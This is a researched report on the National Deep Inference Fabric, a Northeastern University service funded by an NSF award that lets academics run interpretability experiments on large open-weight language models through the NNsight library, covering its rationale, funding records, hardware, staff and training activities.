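# The National Deep Inference Fabric: its founding and its National Science Foundation funding

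## What is the National Deep Inference Fabric, and why did its founders say academics needed it?

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a computing service that lets researchers examine and change what happens inside large AI models without owning the hardware to run them. A team led by the computer scientist David Bau at Northeastern University in Boston develops it. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds it through a $9 million award announced in May 2024. NDIF runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois. Researchers write their experiments in NNsight, the project's open-source Python library, and send them over the internet to a model already running on NDIF.

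### What there is to see inside a model

A large language model computes its output through a long series of arithmetic operations. Training fixes the model's parameters (or weights), the numbers that determine what it computes. The largest models have hundreds of billions of them. Running a trained model on an input to get an output is called inference, the "Inference" in NDIF's name. As a sentence passes through the model, each layer produces intermediate values, called activations, for the next layer. Researchers can also compute gradients, which measure how much a small change in one value would change the result. Parameters, activations and gradients together make up the model's internals.

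Nobody writes these numbers by hand, so the people who build a model do not know in any detail how it reaches its answers. Interpretability research tries to find out. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe its aim as working out what a model has learned in training and what makes it act as it does, rather than just watching its outputs.

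In *NNsight and NDIF*, the paper in which Bau's team described the system, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) gave a small demonstration using Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. They gave it the prompt "The truth is the" and, partway through the calculation, set three activations in one layer to 10. The change inverted the meaning of the output, so that the model produced, for instance, "lie" rather than "truth". Researchers can't do an experiment like this through a chat window, because they have to change the computation while it runs.

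How the developer releases the model determines whether outsiders can do this. Anyone may download the parameters of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, sometimes under a licence. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, keeps the parameters private and usually sells only the outputs.

### Secrecy and hardware

NDIF's founders named two barriers to academic work on large models, one of which was secrecy. Commercial services "give you the answers, but they don't give you any insights" into the computation in between, Bau said in *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to 'democratize' artificial intelligence*, Northeastern University's account of the award. He said companies keep the intermediate values locked up for efficiency. Anthropic's own researchers could already inspect and customise large models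 on a remote cluster through an internal system called Garcon, which the company described in 2021, but academics had no access to it.

The other barrier was the size of the models. A computer typically stores each parameter of a large model in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 530 billion parameters needs about 1,060 gigabytes of memory for its parameters alone. Nvidia's A100 and H100, the high-end graphics processors (GPUs) that a well-equipped laboratory might have had in 2024, hold up to 80 gigabytes each. The model would need fourteen of them, which generally means more than one machine. Llama 3.1 8B needs 16 gigabytes and fits on one GPU, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 gigabytes and fits on two, and Llama 3.1 405B, the most capable open-weight model when the team did its survey, needs 810 gigabytes.

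Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wrote that a laboratory with good GPUs can manage models of up to about 70 billion parameters, but that beyond that size both the cost and the engineering work increase sharply. When NSF announced the award, it noted that models often exceed 100 billion parameters and that no academic platform let researchers see their internal computations.

American academics could already apply for time on supercomputers, but supercomputing centres provide machines, not the running models that researchers need. Each group has to load its own copy of the parameters onto machines that nobody else can use in the meantime, split the model across many GPUs, and then make its experiment work on the split model. The loading alone is wasteful. When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed a standard experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, loading the model into memory took about 6 seconds and the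 experiment itself took about a third of a second. Loading time grew almost in proportion to model size in their tests, which went up to 66 billion parameters. Keeping one copy loaded for many people to share removes most of that waste.

Commercial providers already relied on software that let many users share one running model, but it returned only the model's outputs. Arjun Guha, one of Bau's co-leaders on the project, told Northeastern University that experiments on a model's internals require running it in ways "very different from standard commercial operations", and that infrastructure for doing so at large scale did not exist.

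### Which models were researchers studying?

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues checked whether any of this showed up in published research. They started with the 411 works in the bibliography of a 2024 survey of interpretability by Javier Ferrando and three co-authors. They excluded works from before 2019, works that ran no experiments on models (tutorials, library reports, other surveys), and works that studied only closed models, custom-built models or models that were not transformers, the design behind most current language models. For each of the remaining 184 papers, they recorded the largest model it examined.

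They measured capability with MMLU, short for Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. They took the scores from two public leaderboards as of 30 September 2024. A few models, mostly relatives of Google's older BERT, had no score on either leaderboard, so the team estimated theirs from models of similar size.

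In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, the largest model studied scored below 40%. Only a small group of papers studied any model that scored 70% or above. In 2019–2020, the median open-weight language model that developers released was 2.7 times as large as the median model that researchers studied. By 2024, it was 10.3 times as large.

These numbers are good evidence of a gap but weaker evidence of its cause. A paper that appeared in the spring of 2023 may report experiments from 2022, when there was not much better to study, and because the source survey dates from 2024, the period after February 2023 is short. Researchers also return to models like GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, because earlier work has already mapped parts of them, and cheaper access to a bigger model would not change that. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wrote only that the gap "may also be due to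 engineering and infrastructural barriers". However, counting each paper's largest model understates the gap, since a paper that used a tiny model for nearly everything counts as a 70-billion-parameter paper if it ran one check on a model of that size.

No one appears to have repeated the count for 2025 or 2026, so any account of the present has to rely on less direct evidence. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied AI models across all of science and found that in 2024 the average model developers built was 6.9 times larger than the average model scientists adopted. Nearly half of scientists' use involved vision models, so the figure is only loosely relevant to researchers who study the inner workings of language models.

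*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with a single A100 for each run. The researchers could not get one of their methods to work on the two larger models with an 80-gigabyte GPU. In June 2026, Neuronpedia, a website for sharing interpretability tools, offered these mostly for small and mid-sized models, with Llama 3.3 70B at the upper end. *NDIF*, a 2026 conference abstract presenting the service, still attributes the field's concentration on small models to computing constraints, although the people behind it have an obvious interest in that explanation.

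So the gap in size has probably lasted, but the gap in test scores may well have narrowed, since small models have become much better at tests like MMLU. If the count were repeated today, far fewer papers would probably fall under the 40% line, even if no researcher had moved to bigger hardware.

### A middle way between closed and open

Bau wanted a new kind of access to models. More GPUs for universities would have eased the hardware problem but not provided that access. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024), a three-page memo from July 2024, criticizes both of the usual ways to release a model. A closed model keeps independent scientists out, so few people are equipped to explain a new kind of problem when it appears. An open model cannot be recalled, and Bau's example was Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose parameters Stability AI published. People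 then used it to make sexual abuse images of children, and by then so many copies existed that the company had no practical way to stop it.

The memo instead proposes structured access, in which a host keeps the model's parameters and researchers send it their experiments. They can read activations, compute gradients and alter the calculation without receiving a copy of the model. Bau credited the proposal to a 2023 paper by Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager. *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, written by Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane before May 2022, had already urged this approach on the planners of the National AI Research Resource, a proposed federal pool of computing power and data for academics. It argued that the resource should also host large models, and pointed out that outsiders could "remotely analyze a model's inner workings without giving away its weights".

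To keep users from stealing a company's model parameters bit by bit, Bau proposes restricting how much data can leave the host. An experiment can run alongside the model and send back only a small result, whereas the parameters of a very large model take up terabytes. With a tight enough limit, a thief would need the combined bandwidth of every user for months or years, and a watchful host would notice.

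This argument does not match the project that the NSF agreed to fund. The worry about recalling a model matters only for models that are still private. NDIF serves models that anyone can already download, so hosting them carefully prevents no misuse, but it does make research cheaper and easier. Bau was open about this in the memo, which describes the NSF-funded service as a "pilot deployment" and research on large open models as the first achievable goal, with safety audits and arrangements with industry to come later.

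The following spring, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) put the argument in nationalist terms in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, which they addressed to the US government while it was preparing its AI Action Plan. Tom McGrath is chief scientist of the interpretability company Goodfire; the other two signatories were Sarah Schwettmann of the non-profit laboratory Transluce and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The four compared America's closed AI companies to AOL, which had relied on controlling access to the internet and lost to firms that made the open web useful.

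Their most concrete claim was about reasoning models, which work through a long internal monologue before they answer. OpenAI had invented these models and, in the group's view, still made the best ones. But research on how they work had settled on R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because OpenAI let nobody examine the inner workings of its own models. The four proposed "open inference," in which a secure service makes a model's calculations visible while its parameters and training details stay private. They asked for sustained funding for NDIF, which Bau directs, and similar efforts; a standards group at the National Institute of Standards and Technology; and dedicated computing for interpretability from three federal agencies.

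Part of this has since happened. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead. The submission had named DeepSeek, but the main gains in research papers went to another company's model, Qwen. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) traced the models used in scientific papers up to June 2026. Among the 2026 papers that used several model families, 62.1% included Qwen, 41.3% Llama and 26.2% DeepSeek. Llama's share had been 58.7% in 2024.

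It is less clear that American secrecy caused the shift. Much of the rise in open-weight use came from researchers at Chinese institutions. Among papers that relied on a single model family and had no visible link to China, Dunivin estimated that 9.2% used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026 and 18.5% used another open-weight model. The data cover all research that uses language models, and the figures for interpretability research could differ. American options have also improved since the submission, which described Meta as the only US company releasing large models openly. OpenAI released an open-weight family, gpt-oss, in August 2025.

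### How well the case holds up

If small models work in much the same way as giant ones, a laboratory can study those on one GPU instead. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues partly agree, and suggest that capable mid-sized models such as Yi-34B and Qwen 2 72B could be part of the solution. But they say that these still fell short of Llama 3.1 405B and that many interesting abilities appear only in the largest models. The support for that second point is weaker than it looks, because one of the works they cite for it is a 2023 paper in which Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argue that many abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models are artefacts of how researchers score the tests.

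A better reply is that nobody knows how far findings from small models carry over to large ones. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) lists as an open problem whether mechanisms found in GPT-2 also exist in Llama or Claude, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) calls it uncertain whether techniques from smaller models transfer to the most advanced ones. Someone has to run the large models to find out, but that doesn't mean most interpretability papers should use them.

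Bau conceded in the memo that open weights are already free to download, but answered that most academics cannot in practice use models above roughly 100 billion parameters. The memory calculations support this, and the 2025 review likewise describes such experiments as prohibitively expensive for most academic laboratories. Unequal hardware may also affect whose work gets noticed. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), which covered 5,889 papers, found that researchers with more access to GPUs had higher acceptance rates at eight conferences and more citations, though rich institutions have other advantages that could explain some of the difference. A laboratory working with 8-billion-parameter models can do without NDIF, and one with several good GPUs can work with models of up to 70 billion. The need is strongest for larger models, which relatively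 few researchers have so far tried to work with.

The objection with the least satisfactory answer is that NDIF does nothing to open GPT, Claude or Gemini. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues themselves call this a key limitation. It matters because some kinds of evidence are hard to get from closed models. *Modelpedia (2026)*, a catalogue of 1,026 findings about AI models from two years of a leading machine-learning conference, separates measurements that leave a model unchanged from interventions, where researchers deliberately change something inside it and record the effect. The intervention findings came mostly from open models, since an intervention often requires the weights. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) also argue that whether a conclusion is valid often depends on facts about the model that are available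 only when its weights are open.

Of the two barriers the founders described, NDIF addresses hardware but not secrecy. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say it is technically feasible for companies to adopt the same interface while keeping their parameters private, but companies would also have to be willing. Anderljung and colleagues had predicted that the biggest challenge for a public host would be getting developers to grant access, and they suggested paying developers or making access a condition of using public computing power. The March 2025 recommendations would not oblige any company to take part. As of April 2026, the models shown on NDIF's home page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, were all open-weight, including the only one from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B, which anyone can download.

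## How did NDIF begin, and what did the NSF agree to pay for?

NDIF grew out of tools that Bau's laboratory had written for its own experiments. Bau joined Northeastern in 2022, a year after completing a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a thesis titled *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) searched a language model for the places where it stores a fact, then changed the fact by editing the model's parameters. The models they used included GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and fits on a single GPU. A 2023 paper from the laboratory, *Mass Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the editing to many facts at once. Northeastern's page about the project, *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*, lists both papers among its six related publications.

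Work like this often relies on a technique called activation patching. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example with two prompts, "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of". The researcher runs the model on the Colosseum prompt and copies an early layer's activation at the end of the landmark's name, then inserts it into the same layer while the model processes the Louvre prompt. The model answers "Rome" instead of "Paris", which suggests that the copied activation carries the information about the landmark's identity.

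Bau had written a small Python package, baukit, to make such experiments easier. Its code repository dates from 15 February 2022, according to the *baukit* entry in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Bau introduced it as "a kit of David's secret tools". With baukit, a researcher names a layer, runs the model, and reads or replaces that layer's output.

But baukit works only on a model that the researcher is already running, because it has no way to describe an experiment to another machine. NNsight solved this by turning the researcher's code into a graph, which lists each operation and where in the model to apply it. The researcher's computer can send the graph to a server, which carries out the operations as the model runs. The graph also makes it safer for several people to share one copy of a model. Anthropic's Garcon, by contrast, let researchers run arbitrary code inside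 the model, so each user needed a separate copy.

NNsight's main advantage over its predecessor, baukit, was that researchers could use it on a model running on another machine. On a single machine, the two were about equally fast. When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on Llama 3.1 8B, NNsight took 0.335 seconds and baukit took 0.352.

### Was NDIF founded in 2023?

The evidence for a 2023 start is the creation dates of two code repositories. Ecosyste.ms' *National Deep Inference Fabric* lists 20 July 2023 for the repository for NDIF's server, and Ecosyste.ms lists 20 October 2023 for NNsight's. These dates don't establish when the server first ran, or even that the project already had its name, since GitHub keeps the original date when an owner renames a repository.

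Other signs of a 2023 founding are weaker. An old page on NDIF's website has a 2023 copyright line, but it also acknowledges an NSF grant that began in 2024, so the team must have written part of it later. NDIF's description of itself on GitHub as "a proposed research computing project" seems to date from before the award, but it was still there in June 2024, a month after the award began.

There appears to be no public proposal, talk or blog post about NDIF from 2023, and the NSF doesn't publish the proposals it receives. No source says when the team applied, but the NSF aims to decide on most proposals within about six months, so it was probably in late 2023. Bau's CV lists him as principal investigator from 2024. It is safest to date the software work from 2023 and the funded project from May 2024.

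### The terms of the award

NSF award 2408455 is a cooperative agreement, a type of federal award in which the agency stays substantially involved in the work, though the NSF announced it as a "grant". Under NSF's *Cooperative Agreement Financial & Administrative Terms and Conditions*, the recipient may ask the agency for advice but is still responsible for operating decisions, and it must report any significant administrative or financial problems.

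The award runs for four years, from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a copy of the federal award record. Within the NSF, the Division of Information and Intelligent Systems made the award with money from the Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which funds computing, networks and software that many scientists share.

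No public document names the NSF programme through which Northeastern applied. HigherGov lists no related funding opportunity, and the federal programme number it gives, 47.070, covers all of computer and information science and engineering. The team may have applied outside any advertised competition, or the data may be incomplete. *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) lists NDIF among the office's infrastructure investments, also without naming a programme. Katie Antypas, who directed the office at the time, put its spending in the 2024 fiscal year at about $245 million across 440 awards, an average of roughly $557,000 each. The NSF's first instalment for NDIF was nearly three times that average.

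### What Northeastern promised

The award's public description commits the project to a shared computing service, an open-source software library and a national training programme.

The service was to host "the largest open pretrained machine learning models" and let many scientists run detailed, reproducible experiments on them at the same time. That goal gets harder to meet as developers release larger models. In July 2024 Bau gave Llama 3 405B as an example of what NDIF would serve under the NSF. By April 2025 Antypas was describing a service for looking inside "trillion-parameter AI models". A model of that size needs about 2,000 gigabytes of memory, roughly two and a half times as much as Llama 3.1 405B.

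The library would let scientists write code that inspects or changes a model's computations, and run the same experiment on the shared service or on their own smaller computers. Jonathan Bell, one of the project's co-leaders, told Northeastern that anyone familiar with open-source neural network tools could work on the largest open language models from a laptop. The award description refers to a library "to be created", but the NNsight repository was already six months old when the award began, so the NSF was paying at least partly to develop software the team had already started.

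The training programme was to consist of online modules, course materials and in-person workshops around the country. Northeastern planned to use its eight US campuses for the workshops and to develop the programme with the Public Interest Technology University Network (PIT-UN), a consortium of 63 universities and colleges. Attendees would then help colleagues at their own institutions, including those outside computer science. Training was a substantial part of the plan because researchers in fields such as linguistics and medicine would have little use for the service if they didn't know how to design experiments to run on it.

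The description sets no target for the number of users, models or workshops, and no deadline for opening the service. The full agreement may contain milestones. Without them, an outsider can check whether each of the three things exists, but has little basis for judging whether the NSF got as much as it paid for.

In its announcement, the NSF justified the project mainly on scientific grounds. It expected the results to matter in medicine, neuroscience, linguistics, the social sciences and the humanities as well as in computing. Dilma DaSilva, then acting head of the NSF's computing directorate, also cited transparency and accountability. Eleni Miltsakaki, the program director for NDIF, said it would help researchers explore what makes language models safe and secure. She connected this to the Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, which President Joe Biden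 had signed in October 2023.

### Why $9 million became $6.2 million in the records

The $9 million that the NSF announced was the amount it planned to provide over the life of the project. HigherGov describes the award as "worth $6,191,643", but the federal record counts obligations, the money that the agency has legally committed so far, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the NSF cut the award. The NSF often commits money to long awards in instalments, partly because Congress funds the agency a year at a time. It started with $1,609,400 for NDIF, and the total had risen to HigherGov's figure by 12 August 2025, when the record that HigherGov copied last changed.

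By August 2025, less than a third of the way into the award, the NSF had committed 69% of the announced sum, so it was not behind schedule. If Northeastern spent the full $9 million evenly, it would use $2.25 million a year, and the money committed by then would last until about the start of 2027. Actual spending probably varies from year to year, and the amount committed doesn't show how much the university has spent. The other $2.8 million depended on later decisions by the NSF, and no public figure after August 2025 shows how much of it the agency has committed.

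The NSF is also paying more for NDIF than the $9 million, because separate awards cover the supercomputers. According to the announcement, NDIF would use DeltaAI, a machine at NCSA. The NSF gave the centre nearly $25 million in 2023 to deploy and operate DeltaAI, according to NCSA's *NSF Awards Additional $9.8M for Delta, DeltaAI*, and later added $4.9 million each for DeltaAI and the older Delta. Many other projects use these machines, so only a small part of that money counts towards NDIF. But a university that wanted to copy the service would have to obtain the hardware as well as the $9 million.

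Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy, a private grant-making organisation, for supporting six of the paper's authors, including Bau. Two other authors had funding from Manifund Regrants and the Zuckerman Postdoctoral Fellowship. HigherGov lists no non-federal contribution to the NSF award.

### A revoked order and a threatened budget

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, less than nine months into the award. This removed one of the NSF's stated reasons for the project but not the project's legal basis. Miltsakaki had said only that NDIF matched the order's goals, and the award description refers to the NSF's own statutory mission. Almost seven months after the revocation, HigherGov still listed the award as ongoing. HigherGov's summary does not give dates for the instalments, so some of the increase in funding may have come before the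 revocation.

The NSF has since associated NDIF with the new administration's policy, though the scientific case for NDIF has barely changed. The NSF's 2026 article *NAIRR at 2 years* featured NDIF as one of the projects using the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which it described as aligned with Trump's AI Action Plan and important to American leadership in AI.

The budget was a more serious threat. For the fiscal year that began in October 2025, the administration asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget from $9,060 million to $3,903 million. The agency's spending on research infrastructure would have fallen by 33.4%, according to NSF's *Research Infrastructure (RI) Funding, by Account and Activity*. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists AI as one of three priorities in the request, but the part of the NSF that funds computer science would still have spent less on AI, with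 a proposed $284.54 million, down from $342.18 million in 2024.

In July 2025 the Senate Appropriations Committee instead backed about $9.0 billion for the NSF, 0.7% less than the previous year. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* reports that Congress has since completed the agency's 2026 appropriation.

This could have affected only the remaining $2.8 million, because the NSF had committed the other $6.2 million before the 2026 fiscal year began. Agency-wide budget figures do not show what happened to a single award, but there is no public sign that the NSF cut this one. In March 2026 NDIF still named the agency as its supporter.

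The NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure funds NDIF. In a January 2026 presentation, Apon (2026), a program officer there, said that the NSF would keep the office together while restructuring its computing directorate. The office's operations and support staff would change, and it was getting a new head. NDIF will therefore have to request further money from people other than those who first approved it.

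### After April 2028

No one has publicly committed money to NDIF beyond the end of the award. In March 2025, less than a year into the award, Bau and colleagues asked the federal government for "sustained funding". They suggested several sources: the NSF's Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships; an AI programme at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency; the Department of Energy's programme for advanced scientific computing; and a working group that coordinates AI research across agencies. The NSF directorate has some political support, since the administration's 2026 request named it as one of its three priorities at the NSF, but that is not an offer to fund NDIF.

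NAIRR may be a better fit for NDIF. The NSF leads it, NDIF already uses its resources, and the agency says NAIRR is moving from a pilot to "a sustained national capability". However, permanent funding for NAIRR could cover NDIF's computing time without paying the engineers who maintain the service, and the NSF has not said it will pay for either after 2028.

If the funding ran out, the software would remain available. The team released both NNsight and the server code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them, so another university or a company could run its own version. That would require GPUs, which most of the researchers NDIF was meant to help don't have.

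## Who runs NDIF, and on whom does it depend?

Five professors and a staff of four at Northeastern run NDIF. They write the software, but the computers belong to NCSA in Illinois. The models come from companies such as Meta and DeepSeek, which NDIF does not list as partners.

### The people at Northeastern

David Bau is NDIF's director and principal investigator, so he is responsible to the NSF for the work. Before his doctorate, he was an engineer at Microsoft and Google, which is useful experience for running a computing service.

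Of the four co-principal investigators, Arjun Guha works on programming languages and Jonathan Bell on software engineering. Both fields are relevant to NNsight, which has to translate researchers' Python code and run it safely on a shared machine. Byron Wallace works on language models in medicine and co-wrote with Bau two of the six papers on the project page. In 2024 Wallace told Northeastern University that understanding "what information informs their outputs" is critical if such models are to inform patient care. Carla Brodley, a machine-learning researcher, founded Northeastern's Center for Inclusive Computing, which helps universities attract a wider range of students to computing. That experience is most relevant to NDIF's training programme, though no public document seems to list which investigator handles which part of the project.

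Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman, the principal software engineer, leads the engineering and shares first authorship of the NNsight paper with Alexander Loftus. In March 2026 NDIF listed three other staff: research software engineers Michael Ripa and Adam Belfki, and technical outreach manager Emma Bortz. Of the paper's fifteen authors besides the five professors, only Fiotto-Kaufman, Ripa and Belfki were on that staff list. Several of the others were doctoral students in Bau's laboratory.

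Three engineers maintain both the NDIF service and the NNsight software library, with some outside help. For example, Zhengxuan Wu adapted pyvene, another library for interpretability experiments, to run on NNsight. On its *Get Involved* page, NDIF advertises no vacancies but says it expects to hire student assistants in future and welcomes unpaid contributors to the code.

### Who supplies what

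Bau described Northeastern's share of the work as the software layer, which lets scientists customise their experiments and share very large models. Other institutions provide most of what that software runs on. In the set-up Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues described, a researcher's request first went to a web server on the New England Research Cloud, a computing service for universities in the region. The server passed the request to NCSA, where the model was already running. NCSA returned the results to the web server, and the researcher's computer collected them there. A failure at either site would have interrupted the service.

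According to HigherGov's copy of the federal award record, "subawards are not planned". A subaward is money that the recipient passes to another institution to do part of the work. The NSF funds NCSA directly for Delta and DeltaAI, and Northeastern apparently did not plan to give PIT-UN a share of the award either. The plan may have changed since, and Northeastern could pay partners in other ways, such as by buying services. But if the plan has not changed, NDIF relies on partners over which it has little financial control.

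### From DeltaAI to Delta

When the NSF announced the award in May 2024, the plan was to run NDIF on DeltaAI, which NCSA was still building. NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* called the machine "an ideal host" for the project. DeltaAI became fully operational in mid-November, according to AIwire's *DeltaAI Unveiled* (2024), more than six months into the award. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues described DeltaAI as NDIF's "primary computing infrastructure" and thanked four people at NCSA for their help with it.

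By January 2026, NDIF's website listed Delta as the source of its computing capacity. As of April 2026, NDIF's *The Fabric* specified Delta's H200 and A40 nodes, which are individual computers within the supercomputer. That month, NCSA's *Partnerships* still named DeltaAI, but its wording closely follows NDIF's own description of itself, so it is probably outdated text. NDIF therefore seems to have moved from DeltaAI to Delta between late 2024 and January 2026.

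No public source explains it, but the most likely reason is memory. NCSA's *Delta Hardware and Network* and *DeltaAI Hardware and Network* give the specifications of each node, from which one can calculate how many nodes would be needed to hold the 810 gigabytes of parameters in Llama 3.1 405B.

| Type of node | GPUs per node | GPU memory per node | Nodes needed for Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
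| DeltaAI | 4 × 96 GB | 384 GB | 3 |
| Delta, H200 | 8 × 141 GB | 1,128 GB | 1 |
| Delta, A40 | 4 × 48 GB | 192 GB | 5 |

NDIF's software can split a model across several nodes, so DeltaAI could have run the 405-billion-parameter model. But the nodes then have to exchange data over a network throughout the calculation, which makes the system more complicated and can slow it down. Running the model on a single H200 node avoids this. The A40 nodes suit smaller models.

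Extra funding that the NSF gave NCSA in 2024 probably paid for the bigger nodes. According to NCSA's *NSF Awards Additional $9.8 Million for Delta, DeltaAI*, Delta's half would pay for nodes to serve models that need more than a terabyte of GPU memory. Of Delta's nodes, only the H200 nodes have that much. In November 2024, NCSA's director, Bill Gropp, told an interviewer that the new nodes would support research into how language models train and run, which is close to NDIF's purpose. But NCSA's announcement of the funding connected NDIF with DeltaAI, so the partners may not have planned the move by then.

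Processors could be a second reason. DeltaAI's nodes use ARM processors, while Delta's use Intel or AMD ones, and engineers often have to rebuild or replace software to move it between them. A shortage of GPUs on DeltaAI is a less convincing explanation, because DeltaAI has 608 GPUs and Delta has only 64 H200s. However, demand for DeltaAI may have been higher.

By June 2026, NDIF was using just one of Delta's eight H200 nodes. A trillion-parameter model needs nearly twice that node's memory. To host such a model, the team would have to compress it or get more hardware, and NCSA and the NSF control what hardware is available.

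### Smaller supporters

By June 2026 NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* also listed NAIRR as a supporter. NAIRR probably contributes computing time, since NCSA offers time on Delta and DeltaAI through it.

Open Philanthropy supported six authors individually: Eric Todd, Koyena Pal, Samuel Marks, Arnab Sen Sharma, Nikhil Prakash and Bau. Manifund Regrants supported Can Rager, and Aaron Mueller held the Zuckerman fellowship. The paper gives no amounts. Of these eight people, only Bau was on NDIF's team page in 2026, so this money seems to have gone mainly to researchers who helped develop the tools. There is no sign that it pays for running the service day to day.

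### Training and PIT-UN

The think tank New America runs PIT-UN. In 2026 NDIF still said that its training programme was developed with the network, but there appears to be no public record of a specific workshop that the two organised together. Northeastern or other interpretability researchers organised most of the events on record.

Several of these were research meetings. Bau sat on the senior organising committee of the first New England Mechanistic Interpretability (NEMI) workshop, according to NEMI's *Call for Submissions* (2024), and Fiotto-Kaufman gave a 15-minute talk on NNsight there. In July 2025, Bortz gave a 15-minute talk about NDIF and NNsight at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. Northeastern hosted the second NEMI workshop on 22 August 2025.

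The third New England workshop, on 14 August 2026, is the only one with a published attendance figure, with nearly 300 attendees and more than 100 submissions (Boston University, 2026). But students and faculty at Boston University led it, so NDIF can't count it as its own training. These meetings also mostly attract people who already work on interpretability, whereas NDIF promised under its NSF award to train scientists across many disciplines.

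A course at Northeastern in the spring of 2026 came closer to that promise. Each team had a doctoral student from outside computer science, one or more computing students and a mentor from Bau's laboratory. Over 14 weeks, each team studied how language models represent a concept from the doctoral student's field, and had to write a research paper. The syllabus from Northeastern University (2026) covers activation patching, the technique in the Colosseum and Louvre example, and ways to test whether a model contains a given piece of information. Students used a channel on NDIF's Discord chat server. But the course required linear algebra, probability, deep learning and PyTorch, the programming library underlying NNsight, so many linguists or doctors would need other training first.

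That spring, Northeastern also offered *Actionable Interpretability* (2026), a seminar on making such methods useful to model builders and to experts in other fields. This university course fits NDIF's aims, but nothing suggests that the NSF award paid for it.

There is little evidence of shorter training. *Get Involved* describes a workshop at which undergraduate and graduate students used NDIF to alter a model's internal computations, but gives no date, place or attendance. In June 2026, NDIF's home page advertised "regular workshops". NDIF's page on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, has six models with "hackathon" in their names, which the team last updated between late May and late June 2026. These models suggest that NDIF held or prepared a hackathon, a short event for intensive work on a technical problem. No public source seems to mention an NDIF fellowship.

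Other people have taught with NDIF's tools. Callum McDougall wrote an NNsight tutorial for ARENA, a programme that trains engineers for AI safety work. The conference abstract *NDIF* presents the tools to neuroscientists by comparing changes to a model's activations with lesion studies, which examine the effects of damage to part of a brain, and optogenetics, which uses light to control neurons.

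### The advisory board

In 2025 an external board of eleven people advised NDIF on strategy, its users' needs and its effect on different disciplines. All eleven worked at American universities or their supercomputing centres.

Computing was well represented. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University is a veteran machine-learning researcher, and Sarah Wiegreffe of the University of Maryland studies how language models work internally. Abhinav Bhatele, also at Maryland, specialises in high-performance computing. Duen Horng (Polo) Chau of Georgia Tech works on visualising data and AI models, and Heman Shakeri of the University of Virginia is a data scientist.

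Other members came from fields that NDIF hoped to reach. Timothy Beal of Case Western Reserve University studies religion, Kathleen Cumiskey of the City University of New York is a psychologist, and Youngbok Hong of Indiana University Indianapolis teaches design. The remaining academic member was Michael Simeone of Arizona State University.

The remaining two board members worked for supercomputing centres. Jonelle Bradshaw de Hernandez headed innovation at the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Brett Bode, an assistant director at NCSA, was one of four people the NNsight paper thanked for help with DeltaAI. He gave NDIF a direct link to NCSA, which operates its hardware. No one on the board worked for the companies that make NDIF's models.

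### The companies that make the models

NDIF can host a large language model only if its developer releases the parameters. In 2024 Northeastern expected to use models from companies such as Meta and the French firm Mistral AI. In April 2026 NDIF's home page featured models from Meta, OpenAI, the non-profit group EleutherAI and the German company Black Forest Labs. In June it featured only models from Meta and DeepSeek. Both versions showed only a selection, so NDIF may still have been hosting Mistral's models.

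The largest model on the June page was R1, a 671-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. That is awkward for a project that the NSF presents as important to American leadership in AI, but NDIF's engineers don't control which companies release their models' parameters.

NDIF is fairly safe from losing the models it already has, because nobody can recall an open model, though Bau saw a danger in this. If Meta stopped releasing parameters, NDIF could in practice go on running Llama 3.1 405B, as long as it kept to the licence. The greater risk is that its collection would gradually become outdated.

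Developers can also decide who uses some of their models on NDIF. Before NNsight sends an experiment, it downloads an outline of the model, without the parameters, from Hugging Face. Some developers, including Meta, require people to request access there first. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues rely on this step to keep out anyone the developer has not authorised, so a researcher who is refused access to a model by Meta can't study it through NDIF either.

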